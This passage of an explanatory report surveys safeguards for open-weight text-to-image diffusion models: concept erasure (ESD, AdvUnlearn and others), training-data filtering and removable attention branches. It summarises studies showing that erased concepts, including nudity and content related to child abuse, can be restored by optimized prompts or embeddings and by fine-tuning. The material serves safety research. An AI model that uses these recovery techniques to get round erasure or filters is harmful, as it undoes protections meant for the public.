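L = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t | c)‖²

The model generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little of the predicted noise at each of several dozen steps. Stable Diffusion, the open-weight family that most safety studies use, does this in a compressed representation, which a decoder then turns into pixels.

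Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, describe how the prompt steers this process. A text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers, and cross-attention layers in the denoising network use them to decide what to draw where. The model then exaggerates the prompt's influence, a technique called classifier-free guidance:

ε_guided = ε_θ(x_t) + s · [ ε_θ(x_t | c) − ε_θ(x_t) ]

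Here ε_θ(x_t) is the prediction without a prompt. If the network predicts 0.2 for some value without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a guidance scale s of 7 gives 0.9.

A developer can put a safeguard at any stage of this process, but some safeguards are useless once people run their own copies.

| Place | What the developer does | On a user's own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaves out unwanted pictures | Remains, but further training can undo it |
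| Text encoder | Retrains it so that prompts no longer evoke a concept | Remains unless the user retrains or replaces the encoder |
| Denoising network | Edits the weights that draw a concept | Remains, but further training can undo it |
| Generation process | Steers each step away from a concept | The user can leave it out |
| Output filter | Checks the finished picture | The user can leave it out |

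In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) consider changes made during training more durable for open-weight models than defences that act during generation.

### How concept erasure works

Concept erasure edits a trained model so that it no longer draws a particular object, style or kind of content. A standard method is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023. For a concept c, it trains the edited network ε_θ to imitate a modified prediction of the original network ε₀:

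L_ESD = 𝔼 ‖ ε_θ(x_t | c) − [ ε₀(x_t) − η · ( ε₀(x_t | c) − ε₀(x_t) ) ] ‖²

The part in square brackets is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed, so the prompt pushes the picture away from the concept. In the example above, with η = 1, the network learns to predict 0.1 instead of 0.3.

Other methods replace the concept with a chosen substitute. *SELECT* (2025) describes erasure in general as redirecting a target concept to an "anchor" concept while keeping the model's behaviour on everything else. Both objectives change only what the model generates from prompts that name the concept, so the network can keep the features it used to draw it.

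### What white-box tests recover

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested whether those features remain. They used seven methods to erase ten objects and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then looked for traces of each concept. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognized the erased concept, except in the last column, which gives the classifier's accuracy for unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

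| Method | Plain prompt | Optimized embedding | Optimized text | Unfinished picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD, denoising network | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
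| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

The removed concept returned in up to 71% of pictures when the tester could use the weights to search for a better input, although every method seems to work with a plain prompt. In the unfinished-picture test, the original model performed the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited model completed the rest. This test shows how much of the edited model's ability to draw the concept remains, but nobody would need it as an attack, since anyone who has the original model can use that instead.

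Lu and colleagues distinguish between methods that mainly block the route from the prompt to the concept and methods that make the concept itself unlikely, whatever the input. UCE and ESD seem to block the route, while gradient ascent, which directly trains the model to draw the concept badly, seems to make the concept itself unlikely. STEREO, which searches for adversarial prompts during training, does not fit clearly into either group. It resisted optimized inputs but still completed 21% of the unfinished pictures.

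An optimized embedding is imperfect evidence of hidden knowledge, because the search can use pictures of the concept, which may supply some of what the model lacks. But Lu and colleagues also ran a test that only added randomness to the generation process, with no example pictures or optimized inputs. The concept still returned in 22% to 31% of pictures for UCE and the two versions of ESD, but in under 3% for STEREO and gradient ascent. *TINA+* (2026) used no text and similarly concluded that existing methods may hide visual knowledge by breaking its links to words.

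### Adversarially trained erasure

Adversarial training can make erasure more robust, as it does for classifiers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, call their version AdvUnlearn. At each step, a simulated attacker looks for the altered prompt c\* that best restores the concept, and the developer then erases whatever c\* evokes:

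min over θ of L_ESD(θ, c\*) + γ · 𝔼 ‖ ε_θ(x_t | c_r) − ε₀(x_t | c_r) ‖²

The second term keeps the model's predictions for harmless prompts c_r close to the original ones. The table shows why both this term and the choice of component matter. Here the concept is nudity, the attack uses the weights to optimize the prompt, and a lower FID means more realistic pictures.

| Method | Part trained | Attack success, % | FID |
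|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | None | 100 | 16.7 |
| ESD | Denoising network | 73.2 | 18.2 |
| ESD with adversarial training | Denoising network | 43.5 | 26.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoising network | 64.8 | 19.9 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5 | 59.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.1 | 19.3 |

Adversarial training without the second term badly damaged ordinary pictures. Adding the term repaired most of the damage but lost much of the robustness, until Zhang and colleagues moved the training to the text encoder. Pictures still matched their prompts less well, with a CLIP score (which measures agreement between picture and text) of 0.290 instead of 0.311.

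The method worked better on simpler concepts. Compared with ESD, it cut attack success from 36% to 2% for Van Gogh's style and from 60% to 6% for churches, with slightly better FID scores for both. But these attacks were limited to text prompts. When the attacker could insert an optimized embedding, success rose to 39% for nudity, 28% for Van Gogh and 36% for churches. Inserting an embedding normally requires a private copy of the model, as it does with language models.

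The retrained encoder also protected other models without further training. It lowered attack success from 96% to 16% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, though only from 90% to 61% on DreamShaper, a less similar model. This makes the encoder convenient for developers, but an attacker with access to the weights can easily replace it.

A later comparison shows the same trade-off between robustness and image quality. *TEA* (2026), which also edits the text encoder, reports the best image quality, measured by FID, among five methods that kept average attack success below 5%. Average attack success was above 30% for every method with a better FID.

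### Damage to related concepts

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that part of this cost is unavoidable, because related concepts share internal representations. They measure the overlap with a coefficient κ, the share of a concept's region of activation space that other concepts also occupy. They estimate it at 0.89 for dogs and 0.27 for castles, and prove that

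γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

Here ε is the highest probability that any prompt still produces the erased concept, γ bounds the average change in activations for other concepts, and L limits how much a given change in activations can alter the output. With the same ε and L, the minimum damage from erasing dogs is about 3.3 times that from erasing castles.

The proof assumes that the output changes gradually with the activations and that any robust erasure must shift the target's activations by some minimum amount. It also measures damage in activations, so only experiments can show how much the images degrade. Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods, and none combined strong erasure with good preservation of related concepts. Averaged over five targets, STEREO let the concept return under 3.5% of indirect prompts, but it scored 18% on drawing related concepts. That score was 32% when the target was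 castles and 2% when it was dogs. A gentler method, SEOT, scored 85% on related concepts but let the target return under 24.5% of indirect prompts.

Saha and colleagues try to limit the damage by first removing, from the directions to be erased, any component shared with concepts worth keeping. They report robust erasure without a loss of usefulness. But if Wang and colleagues are right, protecting everything that two concepts share must leave part of the unwanted concept in place.

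### Further training

The tests above left the erased model's weights unchanged. Retraining the model is a simpler way to restore an erased concept, and can even do so by accident. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 on seemingly unrelated pictures could bring back erased concepts. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that George and colleagues observed such revivals with every erasure method they examined.

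*Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports an attack that reversed leading erasure methods based on fine-tuning, and a new method that resisted it better. Similar claims of durability for language models often failed when other researchers repeated the tests, so this one needs independent checks too.

### Filtering the training pictures

Friedrich and colleagues tested whether a model is safer if its training data contains no unsafe pictures. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter generator on datasets containing from zero to 9.6% unsafe pictures, then gave each model 1,000 ordinary prompts and 9,000 designed to elicit unsafe pictures. Overall, 16.6% of the output was unsafe when the training data contained no unsafe pictures, 20.6% when it contained 1.2%, and 26.4% when it contained 9.6%. The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number.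 The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6% unsafe output in a dataset of 8 million and 26.2% in one of 1 million.

Filtering therefore helped, but much less than it did in keeping specialised biological knowledge out of language models. With stricter filtering, which discarded every image that any of four classifiers flagged, 13.6% of outputs were still unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues think the model combines harmless elements into unsafe scenes. A text encoder trained for safety lowered the figure to 9.6%.

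Fine-tuning on entirely safe pictures raised unsafe output from 16.6% to 25.3% in the model trained on filtered data. In the models trained on unfiltered data, it rose less, by 4.4 to 6.0 points. The advantage of filtering over training on the original dataset, which had 1.2% unsafe pictures, therefore shrank from about 4 points to at most 1.3. Unsafe output may have risen because fine-tuning made the models better at drawing in general.

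Combining concepts is a particular problem when each part of the forbidden content is acceptable on its own. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) used a harmless substitute for the illegal content to study the proposal to remove all pictures of children from training data. The best of more than 20 automated detectors found only 94% of the pictures of children, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions. Filtering also made the models worse at drawing related subjects, such as playgrounds.

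Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality from filtering the training data, but *Pristine Models* (Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found a clear loss. The results probably differ because the first study discarded 1.2% of the original dataset and the second discarded about 38%. *Pristine Models* instead proposes training on everything but confining the restricted concepts to a separate branch of the attention layers, which the developer deletes before use. A language model splits each caption, so that "a dark assault rifle resting on sand" trains the restricted branch on the rifle and the shared branch on "a dark object resting on sand".

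| Training | Restricted concept drawn on request, % | Prompt-following score |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 56.4 | 84.2 |
| Safe data only | 5.9 | 79.3 |
| Removable branch | 13.3 | 82.3 |

The removable branch recovers over half of the lost quality but lets through more than twice as many restricted images as filtering does. These figures come from tests that used only prompts, so they do not measure how much training would restore the deleted concepts.

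### Accidents, casual misuse and determined users

In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, prompts that did not ask for unsafe images produced about 1% unsafe output whatever the training data, which is within the classifier's margin of error. Erasure can still fail by accident when a prompt implies a concept without naming it. For example, a request for a jockey at a racetrack can bring back an erased horse. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark that tested five erasure methods, found that they struggled with such indirect descriptions and with harmless things that look like the erased concept.

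Erasure can stop a casual user who types a forbidden request, rewords it a few times and gives up. Adversarial training extends this protection to many cleverer prompts. But the protection helps only while people use the protected version. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 remains public, so erasing a concept from a new copy does not affect anyone who has the old one. Newer open models have not been safer by default. Across 17 models released between 2022 and early 2026, Friedrich and colleagues found that the share of unsafe output on their mostly adversarial prompts rose by about 6 percentage points a year, perhaps partly because the models became more capable.

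A determined user can retrain the model. Creţu and colleagues found that, with the filters they tested, this still costs far less than building a model from scratch. They conclude that current methods of filtering images of children from training data give limited protection to closed models and none to open ones. Even after perfect filtering, they found that fine-tuning could reintroduce a concept. If a developer must prevent even determined users from producing certain content, the remaining option is to host the model instead of releasing its weights.
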